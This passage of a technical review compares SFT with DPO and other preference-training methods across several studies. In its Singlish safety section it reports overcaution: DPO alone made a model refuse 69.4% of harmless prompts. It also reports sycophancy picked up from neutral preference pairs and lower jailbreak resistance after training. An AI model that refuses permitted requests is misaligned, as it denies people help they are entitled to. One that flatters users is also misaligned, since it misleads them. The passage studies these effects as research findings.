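A reversed run uses the same texts, loss and number of examples, and swaps only which answer counts as better. It lowered the number of headings to 1.1 and the average benchmark score to 63.2. Training on pairs with three headings in each answer, and so no difference in heading count to learn, left the count almost unchanged. DPO's benefit therefore depends on which answer counts as better, and does not come simply from exposing the model to more text or moving it away from its starting point.

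The controls don't show which difference between the answers the model learned. With headings there was only one intended difference, but answers from a larger and a smaller model differ in many ways. In pairs from two small Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found that sometimes only the larger model got the right result, sometimes it gave more detail, and sometimes it showed its working while the smaller model gave just an answer. Learning any of these differences could improve a benchmark score.

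The controls show that a preference pair can contain useful information that its chosen answer lacks, but not that SFT is a poor method in general. SFT is bound to fail when the chosen answers are weaker than the model's own, because cross-entropy trains the model to imitate them. A fair comparison of the two losses therefore also needs chosen answers worth imitating.

### Why two weak sources can point the right way

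Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. Picture the correct rule, a student and two teachers as arrows of length one in a space with many dimensions. The smaller the angle between an arrow and the correct rule, the higher its accuracy. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

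better teacher's arrow − worse teacher's arrow

This difference points partly towards the correct rule whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions those errors rarely point in the same direction as the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

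Suppose the errors of all three are unrelated. Adding 0.08 times the difference to the student's arrow raises its accuracy to its maximum, 80.2%. Adding more than 0.16 times the difference makes the student less accurate than it was at the start, and with unlimited training its accuracy drops to 57%, below both teachers.

SFT on the better teacher's labels would do better in this example if training stopped at the right time. The student would reach 81.8%, because combining two sources with unrelated errors cancels some of the errors, and would then decline towards the teacher's 70%. SFT would lose this advantage if the teacher were worse than chance, whereas preference training on a pair of such teachers could still help. The proof shows that preference training on weak pairs can work, but not that it generally beats SFT.

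### Stronger chosen answers

To compare the methods in a setting where SFT could succeed, Geng and colleagues generated answers to 100,000 prompts with seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They formed all 21 possible pairs of models and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT but not preference training, using either DPO on each set of answer pairs or SFT on the larger models' answers alone.

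SFT improved the student only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the improvement grew with that model's strength. DPO improved the student with every source of chosen answers when the best pairing for each source was used. Its gains levelled off once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model did.

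This is better evidence for comparing the two methods than the experiments with weak answers, but it still favours DPO in two ways. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on answers from people and from GPT-4o, so more SFT may have helped it little. And for each source of chosen answers, the results show only the best DPO dataset, out of two for the 3-billion-parameter model and six for the 72-billion-parameter one, while SFT had a single dataset per source.

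Benchmark scores after DPO rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings lowered the student's score. Both preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of another strong model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters, and in both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers much better than its own, which would make this a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

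### The full-scale recipe

Geng and colleagues then trained the same student on pairs from small models, using up to 264,806 prompts. They compared the results with those from training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o picked the best answers from a pool that included answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. The averages cover 11 benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

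| Preference data | Chosen-answer model: average | Student: average | Chosen-answer model: GSM8K | Student: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

Training on the pairs from small Qwen models worked as well as training on data whose GPT-4o labels alone had cost about $10,000. Replacing DPO with SimPO on the same pairs gave an average of 62.4, so the effect doesn't depend on one preference loss.

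However, an average can hide a model's strengths on particular benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, compared with the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come partly from chosen answers that were better than its own. The Llama pairs give a cleaner test on GSM8K, because the chosen-answer model was no better than the student on that benchmark. Geng and Lambert report that SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the student's score from 76.0 to 70.3, and SFT on the 1-billion-parameter model's answers lowered it to 46.4. DPO on pairs of the two models' answers raised it to 81.5.

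A student can also learn differences that nobody intended to teach. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, get Qwen 2.5 3B to ignore its safety training more often than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After DPO on pairs in which the 3B model's answers were preferred, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Resistance also fell, to 79.1, with the official Tülu 3 data, which uses the same prompts, so the prompts may account for much of the drop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from preference pairs about neutral subjects, including pairs made with the delta-learning recipe.

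### A replication with Qwen3 pairs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, repeated the comparison on a different task, in which a model searches Wikipedia several times to answer a question. They collected 7,638 pairs of answers, with Qwen3-4B's answer marked as preferred over Qwen3-1.7B's, and used the pairs to train two stronger students for one epoch with LoRA. The scores measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, averaged over seven question sets.

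| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Tülu3-8B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

The pattern matches that of Geng and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues used ORPO, a preference loss that includes an SFT term. They had first tried DPO, which lowered the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. ORPO brought it back to 97%. The replication therefore shows that adding a preference comparison to cross-entropy helped, but it doesn't show that the comparison can replace cross-entropy.

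Two other choices may have widened the gap. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods instead of tuning it for each. They also removed badly formatted answers from the chosen set but not from the rejected set, so part of what the model learned from the preference loss may have been correct formatting.

They also trained both students with DPO on pairs about school mathematics. Training on the Qwen3 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's average on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 74.7, but this experiment had no SFT control. The labels were noisy because they always marked the larger model's answer as better. Only about a fifth of the pairs had exactly one correct answer, and in a third of those the correct answer came from the smaller model. The student still improved, as the hypothesis predicts for pairs that are right on average.

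Choosing the larger model's answer doesn't always work. Preference pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search models trained with a simulated search engine, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one question set by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger and smaller models trained on simulated searches of different difficulty, so they differed in more than skill.

### Vision-language models

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compared SFT with DPO, which they class as a form of reinforcement learning, on models that answer questions about images. Each model combined a Qwen2.5 language model with a vision encoder, a network that converts images into a form the language model can use. They gave each model general training on 3.2 million image-and-text examples, then trained it with either SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 examples.

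DPO did better than SFT, and its lead was largest on questions that depended on fine visual detail. With one of the encoders, the lead was 4.2 points on reading text and charts and 2.4 points on other tests of visual perception. On science and mathematics questions that rely mostly on the language model's knowledge, it was about 0.3 points.

The training pairs may explain the difference. In one example, both answers say that a window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other describes white curtains. Because the answers differ mainly in what the model should have seen, the comparison concentrates the update on visual detail. To see whether DPO had changed the encoder, Song and colleagues detached it and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from its output. Encoders from DPO-trained models scored up to about 2 points higher than those from SFT-trained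 models.

Song and colleagues matched the number of examples, not the compute, so DPO used about 2.7 times as much compute as SFT. In a further experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, DPO on 3,000 examples scored 60.4, while SFT on 40,000 scored 59.5. DPO takes 8 units of compute per example and SFT takes 3, so one epoch takes 24,000 units for DPO and 120,000 for SFT. DPO therefore scored higher with a fifth of the compute, which makes extra compute an unlikely explanation for its advantage. However, the model's general training had already included a great deal of SFT, so it may have had less to learn from another round.

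## How model size and training budget change the ranking

Most of the models in the comparisons so far had at least 3 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. SFT often does better than preference-based methods with smaller models and smaller training budgets. In one set of experiments, SFT beat DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost to it on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Those two experiments also differed in ways other than model size.

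### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In Li's framework, OXRL, every method uses the same code to load data, update the model and score answers. Each model trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin.

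| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5B parameters, SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points, and the standard deviation across repeated runs of each method was only about 0.6 points. At 7B, SFT scored 7.4 points below DPO and 9.4 below SimPO, although SimPO had been the worst of these methods at every smaller size.

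The ranking changed mainly because SFT barely helped at 7B. It added 23.2 points at 1.5B but only 0.6 at 7B, a gain of eight problems that could easily be chance. DPO's gain also shrank, from 17.9 points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 7B.

A form of reinforcement learning scored highest on the 1.5B model, at 58.0%. The model wrote four answers to each problem and learned from which ones were correct. This took about twelve times as much GPU time as SFT, and Li did not try it on the two larger models.

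The 7B scores are less certain than the 1.5B scores. Li had repeated most experiments with different random seeds, but a bug kept the order of the training examples the same, so most repeats gave identical results. After fixing the bug, Li reran the 1.5B experiments and some of the 3B ones, but not the 7B ones. The corrected averages at 1.5B were 2.1 points lower for DPO and 4.8 points lower for SimPO. An error of that size would not eliminate SFT's deficit at 7B, but it could change the order of the preference methods.

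### Different data, same learning rate

SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers generated by the model itself. A better model has less to learn from reference solutions. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5B model solved only 31% of the test problems. The 7B model already solved 76%, so on most problems SFT replaced one correct solution with another. Geng and colleagues similarly found that SFT improved their student model only when the answers came from a stronger model.

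Li did not run SFT on the model's own correct answers, so the effect of the data cannot be separated from that of the loss. The closest result is from a test of 20 preference losses at 1.5B parameters. ORPO, which includes cross-entropy on the chosen answer, scored highest at 53.9%, almost as high as SFT on the reference solutions. This suggests that cross-entropy can help a small model even without reference solutions.

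Li concludes that no variant beat DPO, because ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. But each loss had only five runs, and DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of this size.

The shared learning rate is another problem. Li's rate of 10⁻⁶ is at the bottom of the range that Geng and colleagues tried for SFT and above the top of their range for DPO. LoRA, which Li used at 7B, often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning in their GPT-2 experiments. SFT may have gained so little at 7B partly because the learning rate was too low to change the model much.

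Li argues that LoRA did not cause the reversal, because it made little difference at 3B. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full fine-tuning, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. However, LoRA could still matter at 7B, where Li's hardware could not handle full fine-tuning. SFT with LoRA also took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B. That is about 27 times as long for a model a little over twice the size, so something else in the setup probably changed too.

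### How much of the gain was formatting

The drop in scores at 3B is mostly due to formatting. Li's strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere in the text. The 3B figures below are from before Li fixed the seed bug.

| Training | 3B: strict | 3B: flexible | 7B: strict | 7B: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
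| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, SFT and DPO both raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one by about 20 points. They made the model better at formatting its answers and apparently worse at mathematics. Li attributes DPO's 68-point gain between 3B and 7B to model size, but the untrained model's strict score also rose by 65 points, largely because the bigger model used the right format.

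At 7B, flexible scoring reduces SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.7, so SimPO ranks first only under strict scoring. DPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7, which is still too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Flexible scoring can pick out the wrong number, which may be why SimPO scores lower on it. At 1.5B, SFT leads DPO under both kinds of scoring. SFT and DPO therefore swap places between the two model sizes whichever scoring is used, though the reversal is smaller under flexible scoring.

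The gains hardly carried over to other tests. On MATH, the 1.5B models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and reinforcement learning all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with SFT highest and DPO lowest. On three tests of science, common sense and language understanding, no method changed the 1.5B model's average by more than 0.3 points, or the 7B model's by more than 0.6. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. The results could also mean that the models mostly learned how to answer GSM8K questions.

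### Why comparisons may help when errors are rare

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a theoretical reason why the ranking might change as models improve. They consider a model with only two possible answers and calculate how fast training lowers the probability p of the wrong one:

SFT: proportional to p² × (1 − p)

DPO: proportional to β σ(−βM) × p × (1 − p)

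SFT's push against an error depends on the square of the error rate p, so it fades quickly as the error becomes rare. When DPO starts, the margin M is zero, so with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, its push is 0.05/p times as strong as SFT's. SFT therefore pushes ten times as hard as DPO at an error rate of 50%, the two push equally hard at 5%, and DPO pushes ten times as hard as SFT at 0.5%.

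This fits the museum example, where DPO changed the direction of training most when the serious error was rare. It could also help explain Li's reversal, since a larger model makes fewer errors. But the calculation applies best to a single decisive token, because a full worked solution has a tiny probability under a model of any size. The usual optimisers also rescale gradients, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean a larger update.

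Xu and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO on MATH, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Training examples | SFT accuracy | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 67–71 |
| 500 | 61 | 74 |
| 7,500 | 72 | 78 |

DPO led throughout, but its lead fell from more than 20 points to 6 as the data grew. The measure may favour DPO. In the paper's main MATH experiments, "accuracy" is how often the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one, which is what DPO trains a model to do. If the table uses the same measure, it doesn't show which model solves more problems.

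### Small budgets and the cold-start problem

Raghavendra and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with SFT alone ahead on budgets below 1,000 examples. KTO gave similar results to DPO.

Different starting models may explain the disagreement with Xu and colleagues. Raghavendra and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not yet learned how to answer, so the first few hundred demonstrations taught them a great deal, whereas Qwen3-8B had already learned how to answer.

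One study compared SFT alone with DPO alone on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. SFT improved all of them steadily as the data grew, while DPO did little for the smaller models on any task. With enough data, DPO improved larger models at following instructions and summarising, but only modestly in mathematics. The study calls the difficulty of running preference training directly on a pretrained model the cold-start problem.

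To see how much SFT a model needs before DPO, researchers fixed the training budget at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none for SFT. They also read 50 of each model's mathematics answers, checking for a correct result, any step-by-step working and the exact format in the instructions. After DPO alone, the model showed its working more often than the pretrained model did, but it didn't learn the exact format and solved few additional problems. When SFT on 1,000 demonstrations came before DPO, the model learned the format, and scores on tests such as GSM8K rose by 15 to 20%.

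Their explanation is that DPO penalises moving away from the reference model, which in this case rarely shows its working. Weakening the penalty by lowering β did help slightly. The DPO loss may also contribute, because it depends only on how two answers compare. If both answers in a pair are worked solutions, the comparison doesn't directly train the model to write them, whereas SFT raises the probability of the whole demonstration, including its format.

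The choice of problems may also have helped SFT. The demonstrations answered GSM8K training problems, while the preference pairs used problems written for Tülu 3. Since the test was GSM8K, the demonstrations probably resembled it more closely.

These budgets count a demonstration and a preference pair equally. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated unequal prices, ranging from pairs costing a tenth as much as demonstrations to demonstrations costing a fifth as much as pairs. Spending a large share of the budget on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

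### One stage or two

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether ORPO's single stage works as well as separate SFT and preference stages. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7 |
| ORPO from the pretrained model | 14.8 |
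| SFT, then ORPO with its cross-entropy term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its cross-entropy term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Two-stage ORPO did much better than the original version, which starts from the pretrained model, but only when the second stage left out the cross-entropy term. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because the two-stage models trained for one epoch in each stage and the original version trained for up to two epochs on the same dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tuned the learning rates for each setup.

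The benefit of cross-entropy therefore depends on when and how a developer uses it. In this experiment, it helped when used before preference training but limited the model's performance when used during it. Fodeh and colleagues found the opposite when extracting structured records, but they applied their SFT-like term only to tokens the model was unsure of. ORPO applies cross-entropy to the whole chosen answer, including tokens the model has already learned.

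The SFT stage can be fairly short. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of the UltraChat dialogues, then applied each of eight preference methods. With 5 to 10% of the dialogues, or 10,000 to 20,000, the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set. That is still many more than the 1,000 demonstrations that largely solved the cold-start problem in mathematics. General conversation may need more examples because it covers more kinds of request than school mathematics.

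Their results also suggest that larger models gain more from preference training. After SFT on UltraChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 1.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the best preference method raised this to 6.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model won 2.6% after SFT, 13.5% with the worst of the eight preference methods, and 21.5% with the best.

Size alone doesn't determine the gain. When a 3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, a GPT-4-class judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 35.6% of the time after SFT and at least 87% of the time after preference training, whichever preference method was used. These experiments show the value of adding a preference stage, but they don't compare the losses on equal terms, because the preference-trained models had more training and different data.

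### Models with fewer than 400 million parameters

Feng and Yang's GPT-2 experiment looks like a direct test of whether a model can learn meaning through SFT, because the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone and DPO alone both reached about 90% accuracy, so a model can learn a distinction in meaning through cross-entropy training when the correct label depends on it.

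But the experiment isn't a real comparison between SFT and DPO. Feng and Yang's version of DPO leaves out the reference model, and on this task it is almost the same as SFT. With only two labels, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference d between their logits, so the two losses are

SFT loss = −log σ(d)

DPO loss = −log σ(βd)

The SFT and DPO losses differ only in β, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2. This changes how strongly each example affects training. When the correct label is already ahead by d = 5, the SFT gradient is 0.007 and the DPO gradient is 0.054, so DPO keeps training on easy examples for longer. But you would still expect similar scores, because with only two labels, knowing which is right also tells you which is wrong, and the rejected label adds no information.

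The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. Full fine-tuning raised SFT accuracy by 2.17 points over LoRA, while running DPO after full SFT added only 0.18 points. The remaining mistakes were often about meaning. For example, the model wrongly matched a question about why Quora users downvote questions they cannot answer with one about why they answer questions that already have answers.

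Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was Shakespeare's own continuation and the rejected one came from the model. With 65 to 325 pairs, DPO improved overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. Resampling continuations from the same SFT model changed scores by about as much, so there was no clear gain.

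*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) used the same model and dataset as the ORPO pilot, OPT-350M and HH-RLHF. SFT ran for two epochs on the chosen answers. DPO ran for one epoch with LoRA because computing resources were limited. A reward model scored the models' answers, and Pant calculated the percentage above a cut-off for harmlessness or helpfulness.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
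|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 | 52 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 | 55 |

SFT beat DPO on both measures, but it trained for twice as many epochs. Pant suggests that DPO did worse because of its shorter training and noisy labels, since many pairs in the dataset contain two equally harmful answers. The model trained with both methods had the most training. Pant describes it in the abstract as best on every measure, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness.

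Pant used only 50 prompts for each measure, truncated answers at 50 tokens, and chose the score cut-offs after looking at sample scores. SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO differ by two answers on harmlessness and five on helpfulness. These results are weak evidence about whether DPO adds anything to SFT at this model size.

### How much room SFT leaves for improvement

If SFT already teaches a model most of what the preference pairs contain, preference training should add little. Xu and colleagues report what looks like an example. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models one epoch of SFT on UltraChat, then preference training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and measured how often each model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, seven preference methods all scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a strong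 SFT model that left little to learn.

That explanation is doubtful, because random guessing would give 50%. There would be little left to learn only if the SFT model ranked the pairs well, and Xu and colleagues give no score for it. The methods have similar results, but they may all have failed to learn the preferences. SimPO's score on the other model, Ministral-3-8B, is also close to chance, at 51.2%.

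Their results on IFEval are more informative because they include SFT. The preference scores are averages of five runs.

| Training | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

DPO beat SFT by only 0.8 to 2.0 points. IPO matched SFT on Ministral and roughly matched it on Qwen, while ORPO scored far below SFT on all three models. SFT did not have the lowest score on these models, and it was not far below most of the preference methods.

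SFT looks much more like a floor in Feng and Pilanci (2026), *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. They trained a one-epoch SFT baseline for each of six models on each of four datasets. They report AlpacaEval 2 results for three of the models on three datasets, and SFT had the lowest length-corrected win rate in all nine cases. On tutoring conversations, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.9% with SFT, 23.9% with ORPO and 40.7% with DPO.

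DPO beats SFT by a large margin, but it also used 3.6 times as much compute on the tutoring data. Feng and Pilanci also report that DPO without an SFT stage often fails to beat a large SFT model, so DPO's high scores depend partly on the SFT stage it is compared against.

People ranked the methods differently from the automated judge. Feng and Pilanci surveyed 107 people, showing them answers from SFT, ORPO, DPO and their own method without saying which was which. On the tutoring data, participants chose DPO's answers 28.8% of the time, SFT's 16.6% and ORPO's 15.5%. ORPO did no better than SFT with people, although its win rate with the automated judge was more than twice SFT's. On film reviews, however, participants chose SFT's answers least often, at 12.4%.

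## Which kinds of task gain from preference training

The subject of the training data also affects which method does better. Preference training can change a model a lot when the answers in each pair differ in the quality that matters, such as the opinion they express. It adds less when a demonstration already shows the right answer, as in much code completion. Both rules have exceptions, and several of the experiments behind them used different data or very different learning rates for the methods they compared.

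### SFT sets a model's opinions early

*Value Drifts* tracked the opinions that models express during training. It started with pretrained Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion, and ran three epochs of SFT on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples that an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

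To measure opinions, the team collected 550 questions on which people disagree, 50 for each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the team averaged these estimates by topic. Two team members checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

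On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak after 9% of training, or about a quarter of the first epoch. Saved checkpoints were about that far apart, so the change may have come sooner. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

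People use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, but training on each also moved the model towards the opinions in its data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Many of the neutral examples expressed no view. In a sample of 500 from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

This result fits poorly with the idea that SFT teaches form and leaves meaning to a later stage. A fraction of an epoch of SFT was enough to change whether an answer supports or opposes immigration, which is a matter of meaning.

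### Pairs with and without a difference in values

The team then ran three epochs of preference training on the SFT models, using 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, SimPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning method) and concluded that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift". The table shows how much the probabilities of supportive and neutral answers changed after training on UltraFeedback.

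| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fits DPO's effect, but not SimPO's. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did, and support for climate action by 0.27. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20.

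All three methods made the model less neutral on every topic in the table. The figures appear to describe the Llama model trained on WildChat, which had probably learned much of its neutrality from refusals. UltraFeedback's ratings reward helpful answers, so preference training may have made the model's opinions visible by teaching it to answer questions it used to refuse.

The team attributes the small changes to a small "value gap". In most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained models with the supportive answers as the chosen ones, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. The next table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed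 for the Llama model trained on WildChat, averaged over the 11 topics.

| Method | Supportive answers chosen | Opposing answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |

DPO could override the opinions SFT had set. On abortion, DPO on the same texts raised support by 0.84 with one set of labels and opposition by 0.90 with the other. According to the paper, DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts it towards others. These averages don't show that pattern, since DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition, a stance it had rarely taken before DPO on topics such as immigration.

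The value gap explains less about SimPO and PPO. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.24 with the specially written pairs and by 0.27 with UltraFeedback. PPO raised it by 0.05 and 0.20, respectively. The UltraFeedback runs were longer because that dataset has more than six times as many pairs, but its small value gap evidently didn't prevent support from rising.

Some of the differences between methods may come from the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁵ for DPO, twenty times the rate for SimPO and PPO. The team attributes SimPO's smaller changes to its target margin, but a lower learning rate would also have that effect. PPO's apparent stability also depended on the starting point. For the models that began with SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 when opposing answers were chosen, more than DPO's 0.27. These figures are doubtful, because the paper reports identical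 changes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be wrong.

The experiment also did not include SFT on the chosen answers from the specially written pairs. Such training might have changed opinions as much as DPO did, since SFT had already changed them within a fraction of an epoch on data not designed for that purpose. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can change a model's values, but not that changing them requires comparisons.

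### Refusing toxic requests in Singlish

*Value Drifts* cites a 2026 report by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that the same pattern holds for safety. SFT also produced most of the improvement in an experiment on Singlish, an English creole of Singapore. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started with SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for South-East Asian languages. The model often gave toxic answers to Singlish prompts.

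The prompts were built from posts on Singaporean internet forums. For unsafe prompts, the chosen answer was a refusal from GPT-4o, and the rejected answer came from SEA-Lion. Harmless prompts had only SEA-Lion's answer, which counted as good. The plan was to train each model with LoRA on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless. But DPO needs pairs, so it could use only the unsafe prompts, while SFT and KTO could use both kinds.

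The tests used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of toxic answers on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic answers on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
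| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 4.5 |

SFT taught the model to refuse nearly all unsafe prompts and still answer nearly all harmless ones. DPO alone made it refuse more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. The preferred response in every DPO pair was a refusal, so the data had no examples of prompts the model should answer. KTO also led to too many refusals when Lim and colleagues removed the harmless prompts from its data. The missing examples therefore explain much of DPO's poor result, and SFT would probably have had the same problem if its data had contained only refusals.

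Adding KTO after SFT cut the share of unsafe prompts that the model failed to refuse from 1.5% to 0.4%, and toxic answers on ToxiGen fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference training teaches something beyond SFT. But they didn't try a second round of SFT, so part of this gain could come from longer training. KTO was also less stable without SFT. The model suddenly moved far from the reference model during training, while its results on unsafe examples got worse.

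The toxicity figures for Singlish are hard to interpret. The SFT model refused 98.5% of the unsafe prompts, yet a classifier labelled 9.8% of its answers toxic, so at least 8.3% must have been labelled as both refusals and toxic. GPT-4o worked from a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the refusals, and the toxicity classifier may have reacted to those terms. Lim and colleagues also report a 99% reduction in toxicity, which matches the fall in unsafe prompts that the model failed to refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%. The share of answers that the classifier labelled toxic fell by 83%.

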